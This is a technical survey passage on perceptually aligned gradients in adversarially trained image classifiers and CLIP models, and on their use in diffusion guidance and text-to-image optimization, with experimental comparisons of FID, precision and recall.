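Training for aligned gradients produced most of the robustness of adversarial training under the length limit, but reduced accuracy more. Increasing λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the classifier more robust. On a different type of network, a vision transformer, alignment with a diffusion model scored 61.02% under the length limit, compared with 42.99% for adversarial training. Pointing the gradients at a single arbitrary image worked surprisingly well, given that this direction is a poor guide to what a class looks like. Some of the robustness may therefore come from making the gradients coarse and consistent rather than from their meaning.

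Even classifiers with little robustness can have aligned gradients. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues trained classifiers against weak attacks. The classifiers had aligned gradients even though stronger attacks still fooled them.

*MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) applied this to image editing. It used a classifier trained against perturbations with a length limit of only 0.05, compared with 3 for Santurkar and colleagues. This classifier was as accurate as an ordinary one but had more structured gradients, while a strongly robust classifier tended to lose fine edges and details. The system also used a discriminator and other constraints to keep the images natural, so the results did not come from the classifier's gradients alone.

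Aligned gradients also appear in networks trained for other tasks. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) found them in networks that assign a class to every pixel, and used them to fill in missing parts of photographs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition models trace the eyes, nose and mouth. This makes it easier for an attacker to reconstruct a person's face from the model.

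### Changes along and off the image manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proposed an explanation based on the image manifold. Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and they treat that part as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has colour values. Turning a dog's head moves the image along the surface, while adding random static moves it off.

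At an image x, let P be the projection onto the directions that run along the manifold. Any small change u then splits into a part Pu along the manifold and a part u_off = u − Pu at right angles to it. A scorer f is off-manifold robust, to degree ρ, if

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ

for random noise u. A small ρ means that little of the scorer's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part. The corresponding condition for the gradient is

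‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖² ≤ ρ

and a small ρ here means that the gradient runs almost entirely along the manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two conditions are equivalent when the noise is normally distributed and very small. For such noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f · u, whose average square is σ²‖∇f‖². The average square of the off-manifold part alone is σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖². Dividing one by the other cancels σ² and turns the first condition into the second.

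Suppose a score rises by 3 per unit of change along the manifold and by 4 per unit of change off it. The off-manifold share of the squared gradient is 4² / (3² + 4²) = 0.64. If training cuts the off-manifold slope to 1 and leaves the other unchanged, the share falls to 0.1. Real images have far more off-manifold directions than manifold directions. Srinivas and colleagues used 128 manifold directions for CIFAR-10 images, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have an off-manifold share of about 0.96.

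### The Bayes-optimal classifier

The theorem doesn't explain why a good classifier should have a small off-manifold share. For that, Srinivas and colleagues turned to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the exact probability of every image in every class and therefore makes as few errors as possible. If all classes are equally common, its probability for class i is

p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

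and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each gradient on the right points towards more probable images of some class, and so runs along the manifold. Their combination does too. (Off the manifold the probabilities would be zero, so the argument uses a slightly blurred distribution that is defined everywhere.)

The last sum equals ∇ log p(x), which points towards more probable images, whatever their class. The Bayes-optimal gradient is therefore the difference between a prediction with the class label and one without it. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same kind of difference, and it was Ganz and colleagues' best training target.

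Srinivas and colleagues also separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, the part that does not. Suppose that cats and dogs appear on lawns equally often. The lawn then contributes the same term d to the gradient for every class, and since the class probabilities add up to 1,

d − Σⱼ p(j | x) d = 0

The Bayes-optimal gradient changes the dog but not the lawn. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that people see a gradient as meaningful exactly when it follows the signal in this way.

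A real classifier only approximates the Bayes-optimal one, and robust training usually treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues nevertheless give a plausible reason why it should mainly reduce off-manifold sensitivity. One form of robust training penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

classification loss + λ‖along-manifold gradient‖² + λ‖off-manifold gradient‖²

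The classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so the classification loss counteracts the penalty on that sensitivity. Nothing counteracts the penalty on sensitivity off the manifold, because the training images do not vary in those directions. In a linear model with a penalty on squared weights, the trained weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so a change at right angles to all of those images has no effect on the output. There is no comparable proof for deep networks.

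### Weak, moderate and excessive robustness

To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness, using adversarial training, randomized smoothing and two penalties on sensitivity. They estimated the manifold directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. They then added noise of a fixed size along or off the manifold and measured how much each classifier's output changed. To measure perceptual alignment, they used LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, to compare the classifier's gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction towards more probable images.

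The different training methods produced the same three regimes:

| Robustness | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to noise along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Stronger than along the manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High | Not aligned |
| Moderate | Weaker than along the manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Most aligned |
| Excessive | Weak | Falling | Falls steeply | Less aligned |

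Srinivas and colleagues call the moderate regime "Bayes-aligned". The evidence for all three regimes is strongest on CIFAR-10, where they repeated the training with ten random seeds. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, alignment also rose with robustness and then declined along with accuracy. At full resolution, they used existing robust classifiers. Alignment again rose with robustness, but none of these classifiers was in the excessive regime.

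In a separate experiment to test the distinction between signal and distractor, Srinivas and colleagues placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, so that the letter carried no information about the digit's identity. An ordinary classifier responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in a robust classifier, as the hypothesis predicts.

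The measure of alignment is indirect, because a diffusion model's direction includes the background, which the Bayes-optimal gradient should ignore if the background is a distractor. The distinction between signal and distractor is also hard to apply to ImageNet, because with 1,000 classes the background often helps identify the object. The experiments support the link between off-manifold robustness and aligned gradients more firmly than the claim that robust gradients pick out only the signal.

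The explanation helps make sense of the weakly trained classifiers. The off-manifold share is a ratio, so multiplying a score by ten makes the score ten times as sensitive but leaves the share unchanged. A classifier can therefore have well-directed gradients and still fail under attack. Training against a weak attack may be enough to bring a classifier into the moderate regime, even if it would count as fragile on a standard robustness test. The excessive regime also fits the loss of fine detail that Rouhsedaghat and colleagues saw with a strongly robust classifier.

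The explanation is less informative about what happens after many optimization steps. Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients at real images, but Santurkar and colleagues' procedure starts with an artificial image and moves far from it. If the image drifts off the manifold, neither the theorem nor the measurements guarantee a useful gradient. This may be why robust classifiers work better for refining good images than for creating new ones.

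### From object classes to aesthetic ratings

These experiments show that several kinds of robust training make a classifier's gradients more recognizable, but they do not test an aesthetic scorer. A viewer can check a classifier's gradient for "dog" by seeing whether it looks like a dog. A rating of 8 has no particular appearance, so people would have to judge whether they like the result.

Part of the theory carries over. The equivalence theorem holds for any score, including an aesthetic rating. The argument about the Bayes-optimal classifier can also be extended by treating each rating k from 1 to 10 as a class. The best possible prediction of the average rating is

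r(x) = Σₖ k · p(k | x)

and its gradient is a combination of the gradients ∇ log p(k | x), each of which runs along the manifold. A scorer close to this ideal would therefore favour changes that keep the image natural.

But natural changes may not be the ones a user wants. A lawn can be irrelevant to whether an image shows a cat or a dog, but almost anything in an image can affect its aesthetic rating, including the lawn, the light and the choice of subject. If the raters liked sunlit lawns, following the gradient of even an ideal aesthetic scorer would add a sunlit lawn to a picture of a shark.

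Adversarial patterns are mostly changes off the manifold, while visible shortcuts are changes along it. In the moderate regime, robust training made the classifiers less sensitive to changes off the manifold and left their sensitivity along it roughly constant. If aesthetic scorers behave the same way, robustness should suppress the patterns, but lawns or dusk streets should still raise the score. Training for more robustness might weaken that effect too, but in the classifiers this came with a steep loss of accuracy. A scorer with a similar loss might no longer distinguish good pictures from bad ones.

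## Guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier

The experiments in the last section used robust classifiers to generate images on their own or to refine finished ones. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) used a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model during sampling and compared it with a standard classifier guiding the same model. The robust classifier gave a slightly better FID, and people preferred its images somewhat more often.

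Dhariwal and Nichol had introduced classifier guidance in 2021. It works like CLIP guidance in GLIDE, but the score is the logarithm of the probability that the noisy image xₜ belongs to the requested class y:

guided μ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The idea comes from Bayes' rule, which gives

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

A denoiser trained without labels supplies the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second. Kawar and colleagues used a denoiser that already receives the class label, so their sampler roughly targets a distribution proportional to p(x | y) · p(y | x)ˢ, which counts the evidence for the class more than once. A larger s favours images that the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence, but it reduces variety.

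### Gradients that the training loss does not control

Kawar and colleagues had two theoretical objections to standard classifiers. The first came from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, who proved that a classifier's input gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss stays the same. A classifier computes a number f_j(x), called a logit, for every class j, and turns the logits into probabilities:

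log p(y | x) = f_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(f_j(x))

Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. The sum inside the logarithm gains a factor exp(g(x)), so

log p̃(y | x) = f_y(x) + g(x) − g(x) − log Σⱼ exp(f_j(x)) = log p(y | x)

The probabilities, loss and accuracy are unchanged, but the gradient of each logit has changed from ∇f_y to ∇f_y + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a logit can contain a checkerboard or any other pattern even when the classifier works well.

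However, guidance follows the gradient of log p(y | x), not of a logit, and g cancels from log p(y | x). Srinivas and Fleuret point out that g does not change the gradient of the loss. Kawar and colleagues reproduce the proof for logits and apply it to guidance, where g has no effect. They also argue that adversarial training would prevent such manipulation because the attack uses the classifier's gradients, but the attack follows the gradient of the loss, where g also cancels.

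A second example from Srinivas and Fleuret does affect guidance. Add a low but very rapid ripple to the loss, for instance in one colour value x₁:

new loss = old loss + ε sin(m x₁)

The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope can change by as much as mε, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, for example, the slope can change by up to 10.

In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) generalized this result. They constructed a classifier's predictions by multiplying the true probabilities by a ripple. As they raised the ripple's frequency and lowered its amplitude, the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the mean squared error of the guidance gradient rose from about 4 to 300. They also proved that a small enough divergence does ensure a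 small gradient error if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities. In a test on handwritten digits, they trained two classifiers that differed only in their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had kinks in the other. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%), but the smooth one guided a diffusion model to the right digit more often, as judged by a separate classifier.

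Even a perfect adversarial attack would not rule out the ripple, because the attack could gain at most ε from it. The case for robust guidance therefore rests on the observation that adversarial training makes the gradients of real networks more recognizable, not on a proof.

### Guidance as an attack on the metric

The second objection is that guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score by fooling the Inception network used to compute them, without making better pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, observed that repeatedly following a classifier's gradient looks like an adversarial attack on an image classifier, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

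Ho and Salimans asked whether classifier guidance improves scores by fooling Inception, and tested this by removing the classifier. Classifier-free guidance, which compares the generator's own predictions with and without the label, lowered their model's FID on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels from 7.27 to 2.43. Dhariwal and Nichol had reached 2.97 with a classifier. Strong classifier-free guidance raised the Inception Score from 82 to 421, although FID worsened to 21.53 as variety fell. Large gains on both measures are possible without any classifier gradient, which makes the attack explanation less necessary, but classifier guidance may still owe some of its gain to fooling Inception.

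Robust classifiers do not reliably avoid the problem, though Kawar and colleagues argued that they do because the classifiers' gradients show features that people recognize. Santurkar and colleagues also generated images with a robust classifier, and the images' high Inception Score was misleading, so human ratings are a safer check.

### Adversarial training on noisy images

An existing robust classifier would not have suited the experiment, because guidance needs a classifier that can read partly denoised images and takes the noise level as an input. Kawar and colleagues therefore took the architecture of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier and trained it from scratch on ImageNet. Each training step went as follows:

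1. Draw a training image and a random time step t, and add the amount of noise that belongs to t.
2. Attack the noisy image with projected gradient descent, in at most 7 steps of length 0.083, keeping the whole change within a Euclidean length of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
4. Update the weights so that the classifier gives the attacked image its original label.

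A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values, would alter each by less than 1/255.

Stopping the attack early matters because a heavily noisy image is hard to classify even without an attack, and full attacks from the start could easily have made the images too hard to learn from. Early in training, the classifier gets most images wrong, so the attack usually leaves them unchanged and the classifier learns from ordinary noisy images. As the classifier improves, the attacks last longer.

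The robust classifier's gradients on photographs traced the object more clearly than the standard classifier's and contained less noise. When Kawar and colleagues changed photographs along each classifier's gradient towards another class, the robust classifier's gradient also made them look more like that class.

### A small gain in FID

For the main comparison, Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each method, using Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model and 250 sampling steps. Besides FID, they measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images, and it reflects the quality of individual images. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated images, and it reflects variety.

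| | No guidance | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale s | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| FID | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from adding a standard classifier, which lowered FID by 2.94. Making the classifier robust lowered it by a further 0.12. Ganz and Elad's refinement of finished images had achieved a larger gain, lowering FID from the standard classifier's 2.97 to 2.53.

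The difference of 0.12 may not be due to robustness alone, because the standard classifier was Dhariwal and Nichol's published one and the two classifiers were therefore trained by different groups. On CIFAR-10, Kawar and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves. The best FID was 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the standard classifier and 7.58 with the robust one. They also tried 15 combinations of attack type, size and number of steps at a guidance scale of 0.25. The robust classifiers' FIDs ranged from 7.60 to 7.67, against 7.65 for the standard classifier, so a poorly chosen attack could cancel the advantage.

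The effect may be small partly because later denoising steps can remove some of what a bad gradient adds. A diffusion model treats fine, meaningless patterns much as it treats noise. Santurkar and colleagues used no generator, so whether a picture appeared at all depended on the choice of classifier.

### Precision and recall at equal guidance scales

The robust classifier's lower recall looks like a cost of robustness, but the two classifiers ran at different guidance scales. Kawar and colleagues had tried several values for the robust classifier and found 1 the best, while Dhariwal and Nichol had found 0.5 the best for theirs. A second set of measurements covers both classifiers at every scale. (It gives the standard classifier a precision of 0.77 at scale 0.5, not 0.78.)

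| Guidance scale | Standard: precision | Standard: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The robust classifier is at least as good on both measures at every scale, so the loss of variety in the main comparison comes from the larger scale.

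Equal scales may not give equally strong guidance, because adversarial training may change the size of the gradients as well as their direction. It is fairer to compare the classifiers at equal precision. At a precision of 0.86, recall is 0.37 with the standard classifier and 0.47 with the robust one. This is better evidence for robust guidance than the FID result. The two classifiers hardly differ when guidance is weak, and the gap grows as the gradient gains influence over the image, as one would expect if the robust gradient is better.

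### The survey

Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images. The images in each pair had the same class label and random seed, and differed only in the guidance. For each pair, participants chose the image they found more realistic and closer to the description, or answered that the two were the same. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the standard one. Excluding ties, about 55% of answers favoured the robust classifier.

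Many people rated the same pairs, so the 5,018 answers are not independent, and counting pairs is safer. More people favoured the robust image in 123 pairs (61.5%) and the standard image in 63 (31.5%), with the rest tied. Chance alone would very rarely produce this difference. The preference was often mild, though. More than 80% of those who chose a side agreed in only 30% of pairs (21.5% favouring the robust image and 8.5% the standard one).

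The survey makes it unlikely that the robust classifier merely fools the Inception network. It does not separate the effect of robustness from that of stronger guidance, because the robust classifier again had a scale of 1 and the standard classifier 0.5. Raising the standard classifier's scale to 1 increases its precision from 0.77 to 0.80, and people who see one pair at a time cannot notice the loss of variety. A survey at equal precision would have separated the two effects. Kawar and colleagues also show a few cases in which the standard classifier produced the better image, mostly because of lighting, saturation and focus.

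### How much noise training achieves by itself

The comparison probably understates the difference between a robust classifier and an ordinary one, because the standard classifier was also trained on noisy images. Kaur and colleagues had found that such training already makes gradients more recognizable, as Kawar and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of adding adversarial training to noise training.

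The effect of noise training can be very large. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *GradCheck*, guided a diffusion model that draws four kinds of sports balls on a white background. They used two classifiers, one trained on clean images and one on noisy images. (They call the second one "robust", but neither had adversarial training.)

| Guiding classifier | FID | Images it assigns to the requested class |
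|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 126.5 | 15.6% |
| Trained on noisy images | 26.6 | 96.9% |
| Trained on clean images, with two corrections | 24.3 | 85.9% |

The clean-image classifier's gradients at successive sampling steps were almost perpendicular, as random directions would be. The first correction gave the classifier the denoiser's estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy image. The second applied Adam, an optimization method that averages gradients over successive steps. Adam alone made the gradient's direction steadier but did not improve the images, so a gradient has to be meaningful as well as stable. The FIDs are rough because each compares only 64 generated images with 64 real ones, but a 100-point difference is too large to dismiss.

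### Later work on classifier guidance

Later experiments achieved larger improvements with classifiers that had neither adversarial nor noise training. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used publicly available ResNet classifiers and changed only how the sampler used them. On the same 128 × 128 benchmark, guidance with ResNet-50 gave an FID of 2.36 and guidance with ResNet-101 gave 2.19, compared with 2.85 for the robust classifier.

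They evaluated the separate changes on sets of 10,000 images, which give higher FIDs than larger sets. Giving the classifier the estimated clean image instead of the noisy one lowered FID from 8.61 to 7.17. Replacing its kinked activation functions with smooth ones, without retraining, lowered it further to 6.61. This agrees with Sahu and colleagues' later theory and suggests that a classifier can be made smoother with less computation than adversarial training requires.

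Another change dealt with confident classifiers. Writing out the guidance gradient gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) · (∇f_y − ∇f_j)

Once the classifier is nearly certain of class y, every other probability is close to zero and so is the whole gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes the result: an overconfident classifier stops guiding early, and the remaining steps proceed almost without it. Ma and colleagues instead followed the gradient of

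f_y(x) − log Σⱼ exp(τ f_j(x))

with τ = 0.5, which keeps about half of ∇f_y even when the classifier is certain. In their tests this lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27. Curiously, the original proof by Srinivas and Fleuret does apply here. Adding g to every logit now adds (1 − τ)g to the score, so half of ∇g would enter the guidance. The method worked well anyway, which suggests that ordinary training does not produce a harmful g in practice, even though nothing in the loss forbids it.

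These results weaken the case that good guidance needs a robust classifier. But they rest on FID, and Ho and Salimans's worry about fooling Inception is most pressing when the guide is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, as it is here. A survey like Kawar and colleagues' would have made the comparison more convincing.

Research on both approaches has continued. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) develops more ways to stabilize the gradients of existing classifiers. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains its own guidance classifier and repeats the argument about arbitrary gradients. Most large image generators instead use classifier-free guidance, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls a mainstay of the largest practical diffusion models.

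A separate classifier still has the advantage that developers can add new classes without retraining the generator, or combine the gradients of several classes to put them in one image. Kawar and colleagues suggested extending their method to CLIP, which would allow guidance by any text instead of a fixed list of classes.

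## Generating images from text with adversarially trained CLIP

In 2023, Ganz and Elad applied robust training to CLIP by fine-tuning its image encoder on adversarially altered images. They called the result CLIPAG, for CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients. CLIPAG improved several programs that optimize images against CLIP similarity, and it could produce recognizable pictures without a generator. Many of those pictures looked like cartoons, and a later model, CLIP-JEM, needed a second training objective to produce more realistic ones.

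### A very small perturbation bound

CLIPAG's adversarial training treats the matching caption as the correct answer. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their captions.
2. Change every image in five small steps that lower its similarity to its own caption, keeping the whole change within a Euclidean length of 1.5.
3. Update the image encoder so that the altered images match their captions again and not the other captions in the batch.

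The text encoder stays frozen, which halves the number of weights to train and gives the image encoder a stable target.

A change of length 1.5, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 colour values, alters each value by 1.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0039, or about 1/255. This is almost exactly the size of the invisible change in the introduction's linear scorer example. The length of 1.5 is half the limit that Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet classifier.

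Ganz and Elad chose such a small bound mainly to preserve what CLIP had learned. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs with hundreds of GPUs, and they had eight GPUs. Fine-tuning on less data can make a network lose what it learned earlier. Strong attacks make this more likely, because ordinary CLIP does so badly on them that training would have to change its weights a lot. Ganz and Elad also wanted aligned gradients more than robustness, and Aggarwal and colleagues had found that weak attacks are enough to align gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found that too much robustness reduced both accuracy and alignment in their classifiers, which is another reason to keep the bound small.

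The effect of the bound's size is less clear. Ganz and Elad compared their bound with one of 2/255 on each colour value, which allows a total length of about 3. The two versions generated similar images, though Ganz and Elad found those from the first more pleasing. They did not try a much larger bound.

Randomized smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the image, made ordinary CLIP's gradients less blocky and helped them follow the text somewhat better, but CLIPAG's gradients followed it best. The evidence for this ranking is a set of example images.

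### Robust training and random views in CLIPDraw

CLIPDraw, which draws with coloured curves, gives a clean comparison because it has no generator that could mask a bad gradient. Ganz and Elad replaced its CLIP model with CLIPAG and kept the other settings the same. The table compares CLIPAG's results with those for ordinary CLIP from the section on GLIDE. Both sets of results use the same 100 prompts, held-out CLIP models and aesthetic scorer.

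| Model guiding the drawing | Random views | Matched by ViT-H/14 | Matched by ConvNeXt | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 1% | 2% | 3.70 |
| CLIPAG | No | 32% | 19% | 3.98 |
| CLIP | Yes | 70% | 31% | 4.14 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 72% | 52% | 4.31 |

Robust training alone raises the drawings' scores well above chance, but random views alone do better on all three measures and require no new training.

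Robustness and random views are at best partial substitutes. If they fixed exactly the same problem, adding the second would help little once the first was in place. The ViT-H/14 results fit this pattern, since CLIPAG adds 31 percentage points without random views and only 2 with them. The ConvNeXt results don't, since CLIPAG adds 17 points without random views and 21 with them. With 100 drawings, the ViT-H/14 difference between 70% and 72% is not meaningful, but the ConvNeXt rise from 31% to 52% is too large to attribute to chance.

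A likely reason is that adversarial training also reduces CLIP's response to small changes that survive cropping and tilting, such as a faint tint. Random views favor a subject that remains recognizable when part of the picture is missing.

CLIPAG started from OpenCLIP weights trained on LAION's data, and both held-out models also learned from LAION's data, whereas CLIPDraw was built around OpenAI's original CLIP. This weakens the comparison slightly, because some of CLIPAG's advantage may come from the shared training data. The shared data is unlikely to explain the jump from 1% to 32%, since the gradients of ordinary OpenCLIP models look meaningless too, but it could explain part of the smaller differences with random views.

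CLIPAG also helped when used with a generator. VQGAN+CLIP searches a generator's compressed image space for a picture that matches the text. On 100 MS-COCO captions, replacing ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG raised the average similarity measured by ViT-H/14 from 33.4 to 34.3 (cosine similarity multiplied by 100). CLIPStyler restyles a photograph to match a text description. When Ganz and Elad removed the network that normally constrains the changes, CLIPAG still produced a usable result, while ordinary CLIP failed.

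### Pictures without a generator

Ganz and Elad then optimized pixels directly, without curves or a generator. The only network they used was CLIPAG, which has about 150 million parameters.

The starting image comes from a very crude image model, which consists of one normal distribution for each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, fitted to images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. For a new prompt, the program draws many samples from these distributions, enlarges them and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the text. This image is mostly coloured blobs. The program then adjusts its pixels in 1,000 steps along the gradient of CLIPAG's similarity, averaged over random views. The main shapes appear early and the fine detail later. Starting from random noise also gave meaningful pictures, so the blobs help but are not required.

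On 30,000 MS-COCO captions, the images had a CLIPScore (CLIP similarity multiplied by 100) of 34.7, compared with 33.2 for CogView, a generator with 4 billion parameters. Their Inception Score was 18.7, slightly higher than 18.2 for CogView and 17.9 for OpenAI's first DALL-E. Their FID was much worse, at 42.3, compared with 27.1 for CogView, 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE.

This procedure still uses random views, so it does not show what the robust gradient can do alone. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* describes a stricter test, which starts from a nearly uniform grey image and follows the gradient of a single view for 500 steps. Ordinary CLIP models produced mainly noise, while robust ones produced clearly recognizable features of the prompt, including famous paintings and public figures that CLIP had memorized.

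They trained one of these robust encoders with a method called FARE, which needs no captions. If v₀ is the original image encoder and v the new one, FARE solves

minimize over v: E[ max over δ of ‖v₀(x) − v(x + δ)‖² ]

The new encoder thus learns to map an attacked image to the vector that the old encoder gave the original image. Here the attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255.

The same researchers also tried to rebuild 100 photographs from their CLIP vectors alone. The images that ordinary CLIP produced had an average similarity to the photographs of 0.99 when measured by that same model, but only 0.07 when measured by DINO, an unrelated network. For images from two robust CLIP models, the DINO similarities were 0.43 and 0.49. This is direct evidence that robust training replaces patterns peculiar to one network with content that other networks recognize. Pictures made from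 text looked less realistic than pictures rebuilt from image vectors, possibly because CLIP places texts and images in somewhat separate regions of its vector space, so even a perfect picture's vector doesn't match its caption's.

### How a high CLIPScore can go with a poor FID

A well-drawn cartoon of the right scene can do well on CLIPScore, which does not depend on whether an image looks like a photograph, and badly on FID, which does not depend on the captions.

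A uniform style is particularly costly for FID, because it moves the mean of the features. The Inception network used for FID gives each image 2,048 features. If a colourful style raises every one of them by 0.1 on average, the term ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² alone adds

2,048 × 0.1² ≈ 20

even if each picture is attractive. Ganz and Elad suspect such an effect, since CLIPAG tends towards colourful and artistic images while MS-COCO consists of everyday photographs. They suggest that better prompts might correct it.

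The CLIPScore may also be high because the procedure spends 1,000 steps raising CLIP similarity for each image, and a related CLIP model then grades the result. The optimized images of Salvatore and colleagues score well above real photographs, which typically reach about 0.3, and even white noise reaches about 0.25. A lead of 1.5 points over CogView is therefore weak evidence of better images. On the 100 captions from the VQGAN+CLIP test, the version without a generator scored 36.8, which is 2.5 points more than VQGAN guided by CLIPAG. An optimizer that can change every pixel freely should score higher than one that has to stay within a generator's range, whether or not its pictures are better.

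Some of the extra similarity clearly came from visible shortcuts. CLIPAG's image for a prompt about a "vibrant fiesta" contained letters resembling "fiesta", and another image contained the words "town" and "tower". CLIPDraw, which used ordinary CLIP, also produced written words. A written word is a much larger change to an image than CLIPAG's training covers.

### Adding an energy-based objective

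Adversarial training constrains CLIP's scores only on images very close to real ones, but an optimizer that starts from noise spends most of its time far from any real image. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), Ganz and Elad addressed this by also training CLIP on images produced by following its own gradient. They named the model CLIP-JEM, after the joint energy models it is based on.

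An energy-based model assigns each input x a number E(x), called its energy, and treats low energy as high probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an image and a text together, CLIP-JEM uses the negative of their CLIP similarity as the energy. Training then has to lower the energy of real pairs and raise the energy of whatever the model wrongly considers probable. Each training step has these parts:

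1. Attack a batch of real images, as in CLIPAG but within a bound of 3, and compute the loss for matching them with their captions.
2. Start from random noise and follow the gradient of CLIP similarity for 50 steps, to get a generated image for each of several captions.
3. Add the generated images to a batch of real ones as wrong answers, and compute a second matching loss.
4. Update the image encoder on the first loss plus 0.1 times the second.

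For caption k, the second loss is

−log( exp(c · s(real image k, text k)) / Σ exp(c · s(image, text k)) )

where the sum runs over all the real and generated images, and c is CLIP's scaling constant, typically about 100. Suppose that the batch contains only one real and one generated image. If the real one has a similarity of 0.30 and the generated one 0.34, the loss is log(1 + e⁴) ≈ 4.02. If training lowers the generated image's similarity to 0.26, the loss falls to log(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.02. The scorer is therefore under strong pressure to rate its own optimized images below real ones.

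Adversarial training stops the scorer from giving a good image a low score because of a tiny change, while the energy objective stops it from giving a bad image a high score. In short test runs, the energy objective alone produced no meaningful pictures, adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic ones, and the combination looked best. Adv-GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that retrains its scorer on the generator's latest images, uses a similar idea.

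### Results with CLIP-JEM

To measure the effect of the energy objective, Ganz and Elad retrained CLIPAG with the same architecture and settings as CLIP-JEM. They used each model to generate 30,000 images from MS-COCO captions, then measured similarity with a ViT-B/32 CLIP model.

| Model | Random views | FID | CLIP similarity × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
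| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-L | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |

The first and third rows differ only in the energy objective, which lowers FID from 82.0 to 26.7. Random views have a much smaller effect on CLIPAG. The poor result in the first row also shows that a robust gradient does not guarantee good images after a long optimization, even though it looks meaningful at a real photograph.

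The second and third rows rank differently on FID and CLIP similarity. CLIPAG with random views has a higher similarity but a far worse FID. The mismatch is greatest in the last row, where the ViT-B/32 version has the highest similarity in the table and the second-worst FID. It started from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has the same architecture as the model that measures similarity, so the score is hardly a held-out measure for this version. Its images also contain a grid pattern, because the network processes an image in square patches.

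The largest version has an FID of 23.4, which is close to an early latent diffusion model without guidance (23.3) but well behind GLIDE (12.2) and GigaGAN (9.1), a large generator from 2023. Its images also vary little for a given prompt. The procedure optimizes for a high score instead of sampling from the distribution p, and almost all of its randomness comes from the starting noise.

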